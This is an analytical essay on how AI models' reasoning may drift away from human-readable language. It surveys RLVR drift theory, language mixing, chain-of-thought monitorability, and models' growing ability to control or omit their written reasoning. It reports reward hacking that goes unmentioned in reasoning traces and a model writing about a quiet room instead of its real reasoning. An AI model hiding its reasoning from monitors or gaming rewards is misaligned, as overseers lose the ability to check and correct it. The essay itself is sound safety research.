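A genome contains no human choices about what to say or show, so a model trained on DNA is a stronger test of whether readable concepts need human data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* (Cowing, 2026) reports that these came from more than 100,000 species, and that researchers found features inside the model that correspond to structures in DNA, RNA and proteins, and to properties of whole organisms.

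One feature in Evo 2 responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Biologists had this concept long before Evo 2, and nobody instructed the model to look for it. But when *LAMBDA*, a set of tests for DNA models, checked the feature on other genomes, it responded cleanly to prophages in some and was noisy or responded to something else in others. Used as a detector, the feature scored 0.636 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

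Evo 2 supports the idea that a network can learn some of our scientific concepts from the things those concepts describe. It is weaker evidence that the network's concepts are human overall. Researchers can recognise a feature that represents prophages because they already have lists of known prophages to compare it with. A feature that matches nothing on any list could be a biological discovery, a mixture of unrelated things or noise. In a search for familiar concepts, it would not count against the model in any of these cases.

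### The same measurements on an untrained network

Even a long list of well-labeled features may reveal little about what a network has learned. Because a sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, researchers often have a language model label them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation. The explanation's score depends on how accurately a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

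In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

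The token "dog" enters a network with random weights as the same vector every time, and those weights transform it consistently. An autoencoder can find the resulting pattern, and "the word dog" is a correct explanation of it. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the explanations' scores fell almost to chance.

The trained and random networks did have different kinds of features. Features in the random networks typically responded to one token or a few at every depth, while features in the deeper layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual scores missed this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though they do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

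The same comparison with an untrained network makes sense for image and DNA models, because a readable feature may only reflect regularities in the input. An untrained vision network would probably give similar vectors to similar patches, so a feature that people label "blue sky" might need no learning. The problem may be smaller for some kinds of data. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, and the probes of AlphaZero also did better than those of an untrained network on many concepts.

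### Adding to language or replacing it

Adding images to a language model's training can sharply reduce the human-written share of the data without much effect on how the model learns language. Suppose a photograph has a 20-token caption written by a person. If the photograph's 196 patches also count as tokens, people wrote only 20 of the 216 tokens, or 9%. But a model like LLaVA learns by predicting the text and not the patches, so training still pushes it to use words as the captions do. A model that also generates images has to predict image tokens too, so the human-written share is a better measure of what shapes it. Developers can also have a model write the captions, as Koepke and colleagues did for their test. The model being trained then learns from less human-written text, even though it still learns by predicting words.

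The comparisons with human judgements suggest that adding images is more likely to bring a model's concepts closer to ours than to push them away, especially for how things look and feel. None of these studies trained two models on the same text, one with images and one without, and tested whether people could follow the reasoning of both equally well. The risk of losing track of a model's reasoning seems greatest if it starts to do part of that reasoning in image vectors instead of words, because people can't view those vectors unless the model turns them into a picture.

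Replacing language is a much larger change, because a model trained only on video or sensor readings has no chain of thought in words. Anyone who wants to know why it did something has to rely on its internals. The evidence suggests that these would contain many of our broad categories, but it is less certain that they would contain fine distinctions or concepts that are hard to see in a picture. For example, a household robot's network might separate knives from spoons very well, but someone monitoring the robot would also need to know whether it was passing a knife to a guest or threatening the guest with it, and whether its owner had given permission to open a drawer.

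People can supply some of this afterwards by labelling recordings and training a probe to recognise permission. The probe will work only if the network distinguishes situations with permission from those without it, and predicting the next frame may not require that distinction. A developer could also attach a language model to describe the robot's actions in plain English, but the description would come from a second network and could be plausible without matching what led the first one to move the arm.

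## How reinforcement learning changes the language of reasoning

A language model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still reasons in words, unlike a model trained only on video, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it uses those words as people do. Even a clumsy web page or a synthetic textbook gives a model some wording to imitate, whereas in RLVR the model generates the wording itself.

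### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

1. *Prompt.* The training software picked 32 questions. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags.
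2. *Reasoning and answer.* The model wrote 16 responses to every question, or 512 in all. A response could run to tens of thousands of tokens.
3. *Check.* A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against tests. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags properly.
4. *Comparison.* The software gave each response an "advantage", A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 responses to that question.
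5. *Update.* Training adjusted the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four of the 16 responses are right and all 16 use the tags, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns almost nothing from the question.

The advantage applies to the whole response. Suppose a model writes "turn the whale over" where a person would write "swap the two sides of the equation", and then gets the right answer. The update makes the whole response more likely, including that phrase. As with data filtered by a program, a phrase becomes more common if it appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones, whether or not it helps the model.

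R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 training steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained the model without example answers because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. It included a small penalty on the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy, but replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's change without keeping it close to the English it started with.

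Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token of a written example, including the reasoning. If the example contains "swap the two sides" and the model gives that phrase a probability of 1%, its loss on the phrase is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The loss is the same even if the model's own phrase would have led to the right answer.

### How far the wording can move

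In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller turned this contrast into mathematics. Let x be a problem, z the reasoning and y the answer. P is the distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write, and π is the model's distribution. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over problems x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

The drift is large if the model rarely writes what people often write. P is fixed but unknown in the theorems, because nobody can calculate it. R(π) is the expected reward, here the average probability of a correct answer.

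1. *RLVR sets no limit on drift.* Among all possible runs from a given starting model in which the expected reward never falls, sup LD(π) = ∞. In other words, some run exceeds any limit one might name.
2. *Imitation does set a limit.* For a given starting model and a given source of examples D, there is a finite number γ such that LD(π) ≤ γ in every run in which the cross-entropy on D never rises.
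3. *Limiting drift limits reward.* For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ > ε that allows a higher reward: the maximum of R(π) over models with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the maximum over models with LD(π) ≤ ε.

The simplest case has one problem and two possible pieces of reasoning, one readable and one odd. Both always lead to the right answer, and people write the readable one 99% of the time.

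| Who writes | Readable reasoning | Odd reasoning | Expected reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| A model with the habits reversed | 1% | 99% | 1 | 4.5 nats |
| A model that is readable once in a million times | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 1 | 13.6 nats |

The figure in the second row is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reward is the same in every row, so RLVR does not favour one model over another. Fine-tuning on human-written text would strongly favour human usage, because the reversed model has a cross-entropy of 4.56 nats on that text, while a model that imitates it perfectly has 0.06.

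The proof of the first theorem uses the same idea. Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As the imaginary model's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift has no upper limit.

### Possible drift and likely drift

These theorems describe what could happen. Their definition of an RLVR run includes any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, whereas real training takes small steps from a model that already writes ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, citing research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They also accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular RLVR run. The limit γ is finite but may be very large.

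The third theorem is the most alarming, but it doesn't show that developers must choose between capable models and readable ones, because a model can satisfy it by changing only its answers. Suppose people and a model write identical reasoning about a puzzle, after which people answer correctly 60% of the time and the model 99.9%. The drift is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.999) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.001), or about 2.1 nats. If the model never made a mistake, the drift would be infinite, however clear its English was.

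Sullivan and Koller reply that this is still language drift. They argue that if a model gave the right answer to a problem people usually get wrong, but kept the usual human reasoning, it would have to be using the words in a different sense. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that a few people find. If one person in a hundred solves a puzzle with a clear argument, a model that always gives that argument has moved far from typical human text without becoming harder to read.

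The measure can also make a serious problem look small. Suppose a model writes like people half the time and uses a private code the other half. If people never write anything in that code, the model's drift is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, a third of the figure for the model that was merely better at the puzzle. KL divergence from human text, though a natural way to define drift, doesn't track how well a person could follow what the model writes.

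### Familiar and novel problems

Sullivan and Koller expect drift in practice to depend on whether the model can already solve the problems. If it can, RLVR only has to make good behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly says that DeepSeek's training moves the right answer to first place if it is already among the model's top 15 guesses. A model that can't yet solve the problems has to find new behaviour, and may start using words in new ways as it does.

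To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times to imitate written solutions. The problems were fairly familiar to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already gave the right answer about 61% of the time but often went on to write more questions and answers. Much of what it had to learn was when to stop, and RLVR raised its accuracy to 79%. The problems were new to the other two models. Accuracy rose from about 8% to 23% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 3% to 12% for Gemma 3 1B.

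They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten different points and had other models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. In one test the readers were three small chat models from different developers. In the other they were the remaining four models from the same set of five runs. The table compares RLVR with imitation, and a negative number means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow:

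| Readers | Llama (novel) | Gemma (novel) | Qwen (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Models from the other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The pattern held among models of similar accuracy. The second row suggests that separate RLVR runs diverge. Llama models trained with RLVR on the same problems, from the same starting weights, were worse at following one another's reasoning than Llama models trained by imitation were. A developer therefore can't assume that a model from a parallel run will make a good monitor. The test favors imitation, though, because all five imitation runs learned from the same written solutions.

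The comparison between familiar and novel problems depends on three models, and the problems were familiar to only one of them, Qwen. Qwen was also the largest and much the best at mathematics, so its size or ability, rather than familiarity, could explain the difference. The guessing test also penalises reasoning that leaves the decisive step until late, even if the language is normal. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and one dataset, and they did not test the third theorem experimentally.

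The observed drift is mild. In a problem about a $100 grooming bill, the Llama model trained with RLVR wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the problem never gives the price of the dog. Elsewhere it multiplied the number of customers by the number of DVDs and labeled the result as customers. A person can work out what happened in both cases. Some of the oddities may be a weak model's mistakes rather than effects of RLVR, since a Gemma model trained by imitation wrote that 15 − 15 = 5.

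*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports the distinction between familiar and novel tasks with even smaller models, whose reasoning consisted of moves in a puzzle. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves. On harder ones, it more often produced correct moves that were absent before, but it also reinforced more wrong ones. The study is evidence that hard problems produce new behaviour, but it can't show whether they also produce new language, because these models wrote no prose.

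*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a similar test for larger models, on 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. It gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the most accurate, ranked first and third, so strong reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow. Reasoning that skips steps would also do badly on this test, even if it were in plain English.

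### Mixed languages

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were lower. Sullivan and Koller cite the lower coding scores as support for their third theorem, but the difference was small. They also note that bilingual people mix languages too, so it is unclear how much of the model's mixing counts as drift.

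Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which mixing appears. They gave related models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese:

| Model | Training | Problems with mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning and human feedback added | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
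| QwQ-32B (later version) | RLVR | 29.2% |

Language mixing increased across successive checkpoints from another model's RLVR run. Among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages earned higher rewards on average, so the updates made mixing more likely without any direct reward for it.

Some switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in response to Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Blocking tokens may also lower accuracy by itself. The models in the table differ in more than one stage of training, so the evidence for a link between RLVR and mixing is suggestive but not firm. DeepSeek's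 two models even came out the other way round in this test. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, perhaps because Li and colleagues always took each model's most probable next token.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages mostly while reasoning, then answer in the language of the question, as one would expect if training puts pressure mainly on the answer. Mixing also increased with task difficulty, so it may be most common where people most need to check the reasoning. A reader who knows both languages could still follow it, and translation software would help other readers.

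Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to follow. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000, though nobody had trained the model to write it. The word helps readers see where the model goes back over its work.

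### Passages that people cannot read

More worrying passages are in no human language, or use ordinary words in ways that make no sense. Sullivan and Koller quote lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" from GPT-5's reasoning in a test by the evaluation organisation METR. They also cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that found unreadable text in the hidden reasoning of other leading models.

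An unreadable passage might be a harmless glitch or part of how the model solves the problem. Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller summarise, tested this by removing such passages from otherwise valid reasoning, and accuracy fell considerably. The result fits the idea of a private code, but the passages might also help by giving the network more steps in which to calculate, whatever words they contain. Cutting text out of the middle of an argument could also disrupt what follows. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could replace the passages with other nonsense of the same length. If accuracy recovered, the particular words would not matter.

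Sampling settings can also cause nonsense. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature in a later stage of R1's training because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. Models also don't need RLVR to read text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used only prompts to get models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use with little loss. The models already had this ability, so RLVR would only have to bring it out.

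Some drift looks more like workplace jargon. Users of Anthropic's models have named the models' style "Claudish" and built translators for it. One example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", means that only owners can merge. A programmer could quickly learn to read this. We can't tell from this example whether RLVR caused the style, or whether the model's hidden reasoning resembles it.

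Estimates of how common unreadable reasoning is also depend on how researchers look for it. *CLORE* (2026) used three AI judges to estimate what percentage of a response is meaningless, garbled or irrelevant to the problem, and told them that a correct answer can still contain such text. Jose also used an AI judge. Emmons and colleagues' AI grader gave five reasoning models near-perfect scores and rated no reasoning below 2 out of 4. They graded only correct answers, so they would have missed nonsense that appears when a model is stuck. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for readability, even though it was built from the same pretrained model as R1-Zero. DeepSeek's examples and language reward probably contributed to that score.

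### Drifted reasoning as training data

The limit in the second theorem depends on the training examples, so imitation doesn't always keep a model close to human usage. If a developer trains a new model on text from the model with reversed habits in the earlier example, a perfect student also writes the odd reasoning 99% of the time and has a drift of 4.5 nats. Fine-tuning pushes the student away from human usage in this case, because it lowers cross-entropy and a student that wrote as people do would have a cross-entropy of 4.56 on these examples.

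The formula for the limit includes the largest ratio between how often something appears in human writing and how often it appears in the examples. If people nearly always use the readable reasoning and the examples contain it once in a million times, that ratio is about a million. The limit is still finite, but it offers no practical protection. The developer could then apply RLVR, which has no such limit, to the student and use the results to train the next model. Language could in principle drift a little further with each generation, even if every imitation stage obeyed the theorem.

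Developers already train on such text. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from the development of R1 to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. K2-Horizon's developers put trillions of tokens of worked reasoning into pretraining, where it can affect the natural language prior. Some may also enter training data by accident. Science News reports that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model could have included output from OpenAI's and other companies' models.

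There is little direct evidence that drift passes on in this way. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned mixed languages on 21.2% of the Chinese problems, compared with 14.8% for the pretrained Qwen model it started from. But the fine-tuned model's reasoning went almost twice as long between switches, so by that measure it mixed languages less.

Developers have a reason to train models on text that people find hard to read. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on four kinds of reasoning: R1's own, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of it, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it, and reasoning that an algorithm had produced and verified. R1's own reasoning led to the best performance, but people rated it the least interpretable, at 3.39 out of 5, and rated the mental effort of reading it at 4.59 out of 5. *Do Cognitively Interpretable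 Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds that R1's reasoning was best for three of the four models. The main complaint seems to be that R1 rambles, which is tiring to read but much less of a problem for monitoring than words with private meanings.

Imitation can also move a model back towards human usage, as DeepSeek intended with its conversational examples. A developer could have a model rewrite drifted reasoning in plain English before training a student model on it. But if the reasoning contained information in a private code that the rewriter did not understand, the rewritten version would leave it out, and the student might learn less. The developer would then face the same choice between accuracy and readability when preparing the data.

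### Learning from experience

Two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning think developers should move further from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they predict that AI agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data in today's systems. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, so people had written about 0.1% of its proofs.

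Silver and Sutton extend the argument to the language a model reasons in. A model that can add tokens to its own context can in principle carry out any algorithm, and they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for this. An agent might learn to reason in symbols or continuous numbers instead. They also see a danger in copying human thought, since an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits and would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better. They accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, but they discuss this risk in only one sentence.

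Their argument about language is plausible. But even if a better medium for reasoning exists, training that starts from a model that uses English may never reach it. RLVR has so far begun with models pretrained on human text, and it often improves them by strengthening what they already do. The drift in Sullivan and Koller's experiments amounted to mislabelled DVDs, which is far from a new language of thought.

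That protection would disappear if developers dropped human text altogether. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to attempt this. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, and expects agents to develop "non-human strategies" for reasoning. Such an agent would not start with a tendency to reason in natural language. People trying to understand it would be in the same position as the grandmasters with AlphaZero, but the agent might be acting in the world instead of playing chess.

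In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the forecast that powerful future systems may resemble MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned games by reinforcement learning, more than they resemble language models. But Byrnes strongly rejects the suggestion that making them follow instructions or care about people would be straightforward. If Byrnes is right on both points, developers would lose readable reasoning just when they most needed to check what a system was trying to do.

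Silver and Sutton respond to the worry about control by proposing that agents keep learning from people's feedback. A user could report whether a cake tasted good or a fitness plan worked, and the system could adjust its rewards to match. The same method could in principle reward reasoning that people can follow, as DeepSeek's language reward crudely did. But reasoning that is easy to follow could still leave out how the model reached its answer.

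## What measurements on recent models say about the cause

In late 2025, most measures suggested that people and monitoring models could learn a lot from what leading models wrote while reasoning. By late 2026, they could learn less. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways besides their training data, so the decline alone does not show that a smaller share of human-written text caused it.

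### What changed in a year

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested OpenAI's models and some from other companies. They gave one model's reasoning to a second model, the monitor, and asked it to predict something about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on an impossible coding task. They scored the result as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

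A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and correctly clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.76. A coin toss would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. Clear reasoning in French would score badly with a monitor that couldn't process French, and odd phrases would lower the score only if they obscured information the monitor needed.

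Most models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not make models materially harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, although it took more compute to run. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily harder to follow, and it also matters whether its ability comes from a stronger network or from more written steps.

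OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released that September, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more. In a few tests, including one about destructive actions, its reasoning remained less informative even when it was longer, while on a set of encoded science questions it improved.

UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. The change is mild and resembles workplace jargon more than a private language. People could generally still understand the reasoning, and UK AISI expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. It also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in the later stages of long tasks.

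UK AISI's tests of other models gave similar results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The institute tests models as companies deliver them, so it can more easily establish that these properties are changing than why.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

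In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI looked separately at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It measured their effects on two proxies for monitorability:

- *No-CoT capability* is what a model can do when it has to answer at once, without a chain of thought. Researchers often express it as a time horizon. If a model solves half of the problems that take skilled people ten minutes, its horizon is ten minutes.
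- *CoT controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write only in lower-case letters or to avoid a certain word.

High scores are bad for monitoring in both cases. A model that can solve a problem internally doesn't have to write out its reasoning, and one that can control what it writes in its reasoning might be able to leave out something a reader should see.

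Lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI calls these proxies for monitorability imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

These measurements are imperfect because they test what a model can do, which may differ from what it usually does. A person who can multiply 17 by 24 in their head might still work it out on paper. Similarly, a model that can write in lower case when told to may never have used that control over its writing to conceal anything.

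The result for model-generated data is the most relevant to dilution, but it doesn't follow from the grounding argument, because a model can have more control over its reasoning and still use every word as people do.

### How much models can do without writing

UK AISI estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

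A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks, including logic puzzles, programming and science questions. It put the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon had been about three minutes.

The range is wide because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Fitting a curve to the 31 tests with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers considered this implausible, so they added ten imaginary tests with tasks lasting two to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Instead leaving out the tests Astra had nearly mastered gave nine minutes. The raw scores are firmer evidence of a large change. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on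 33 of the 37 tests, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% to 77%.

The change also came sooner than researchers had expected. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had projected a horizon of about 25 minutes by 2030. It suggested that three minutes might be enough for a simple decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term plans. A model with a half-hour horizon can do more reasoning that no reader sees, though solving a half-hour mathematics problem is not the same as planning for half an hour.

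In one of the smaller experiments, the researchers added a list of numbers, counting up from one, to the end of each question. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, even though the numbers were unrelated to the problem. This makes it more plausible that some of the unreadable passages in models' reasoning help only by giving the network more steps, rather than by serving as a private code.

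### Why better prediction can mean less writing

The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes sense because human text often leaves out the working. An invented example is "The school ordered 17 boxes of 24 pencils, 408 in all". To give "408" a high probability, a network has to do the multiplication before it writes the number. A worked solution would include the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each easy to predict from the one before. People write the short version far more often, so a network that gets better at predicting human text has to learn to do more of the missing steps without writing them down.

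This weakens the dilution account, because a model can fit its corpus better and show less of its reasoning even if people wrote the entire corpus.

Kang and colleagues found that rephrased pages, a form of synthetic data, help a model predict human text. A model that predicts better could also write down less of its reasoning. Legibility would then fall along with the human share of the data, as the dilution account predicts, but the cause would be better prediction rather than a weaker tie to human language.

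Training on synthetic text that spells out every step might give a network less practice at doing the steps without writing them out, or it might teach the steps so thoroughly that the network no longer needs to write them. Researchers could test which happens by training two models to the same perplexity, one on problems with the steps written out and one on problems without them.

The meaning of a perplexity figure also depends on the text it was measured on. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's published record of its pretraining progress, reports how well its base models predicted the company's own code. Private code is useful for this because outsiders can't publish it on the web, where a model might train on it. But code is a narrow sample of human communication, and models now write much of the code at leading companies, so a model that predicts it better hasn't necessarily moved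 closer to how people tell stories or argue. Improvements in predicting one kind of text usually extend to others, so the link probably holds for ordinary prose too, but a figure for code can't establish that.

draganover has urged all the leading developers to publish the relationship between their models' perplexity and what those models can do without written reasoning. It would be more useful for the grounding argument if they gave separate perplexities for code, for human prose written before ChatGPT and for model-written text. If unwritten reasoning followed all three equally closely, the cause would probably be general ability. If it followed code much more closely than conversation, that would suggest that practice at calculation mattered more than a closer fit to human language.

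### How much architecture explains

Astra's architecture may also give it an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, also called looping, in part of the model. The looped part can do more calculations in sequence before the model produces each token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, press accounts compare the design to one Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

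If looping were the main cause of Astra's improvement, the gains should be largest on tasks with many dependent steps. The evidence is mixed. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 scored 1%. It also followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. But its score on sudoku, which also needs many dependent steps, rose only from 25% to 31%. An ordinary transformer with better pretraining might show a similar pattern.

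When OpenAI released Astra, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, said the company believed that monitorability had fallen because the model was more intelligent, not because of its architecture or any direct pressure on its reasoning. That fits the result for perplexity. But the jump was much larger than earlier trends implied, so either pretraining had started to improve faster or something else had changed as well. Outsiders can't tell which without a version of Astra that has the same training but no loops.

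OpenAI's study and the earlier experiments on looped models both found that changing a model's architecture can make its reasoning less visible. The evidence that this applies to Astra is weaker.

### Control over the written reasoning

In March 2026, models' control over their chains of thought looked like a minor concern. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway.

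Six months later the scores were very different:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (UK AISI) | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning (UK AISI) | not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's figures cover only reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control and Astra tends to write less. Shorter reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage. UK AISI used its own test, which is probably why its scores for both models are higher.

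When a model has more control over its reasoning, that reasoning is not always less informative. In one of OpenAI's examples, the three models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to follow the instruction, then didn't follow it. Sol wrote little more than one line of symbols. Astra followed the instruction and set out the derivation, so its reasoning was the most useful of the three, although it looked the strangest. On another question, Astra was told to think about something else. It still gave the right answer, but its reasoning described a quiet room in ordinary English and did not explain the answer.

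The second example also shows how the two proxies are connected. Astra could write about a room because it didn't need to write out its reasoning to find the answer. On harder problems it would have needed to, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning in unrelated text. As models become able to solve harder problems without written reasoning, they will also be able to write about other things while solving them.

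Reinforcement learning might raise or lower a model's control over its reasoning depending on what the training rewards. In March, OpenAI reported that a small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. By November, it had reported that reinforcement learning can increase control. Training on mathematics alone tends to make reasoning longer and doesn't reward following instructions about wording. Training on a wider range of tasks often rewards following instructions closely, and the model might then also follow them in its reasoning. This explanation is a guess, though, because the two results come from very different models.

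Differences between companies' models suggest that training method affects a model's control over its reasoning as much as ability does. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, even Google's weaker Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models. If control depended only on ability, weak Gemini models would not have more of it than strong OpenAI models.

One possible difference is whether the reasoning itself was graded during training. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward could depend on the visible reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the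 reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

This is better evidence of a cause than any comparison between released models, because the runs differed only in what the reward was based on. Synthetic text, greater ability and architecture are not the cause. Having people rate the reasoning could have the same effect.

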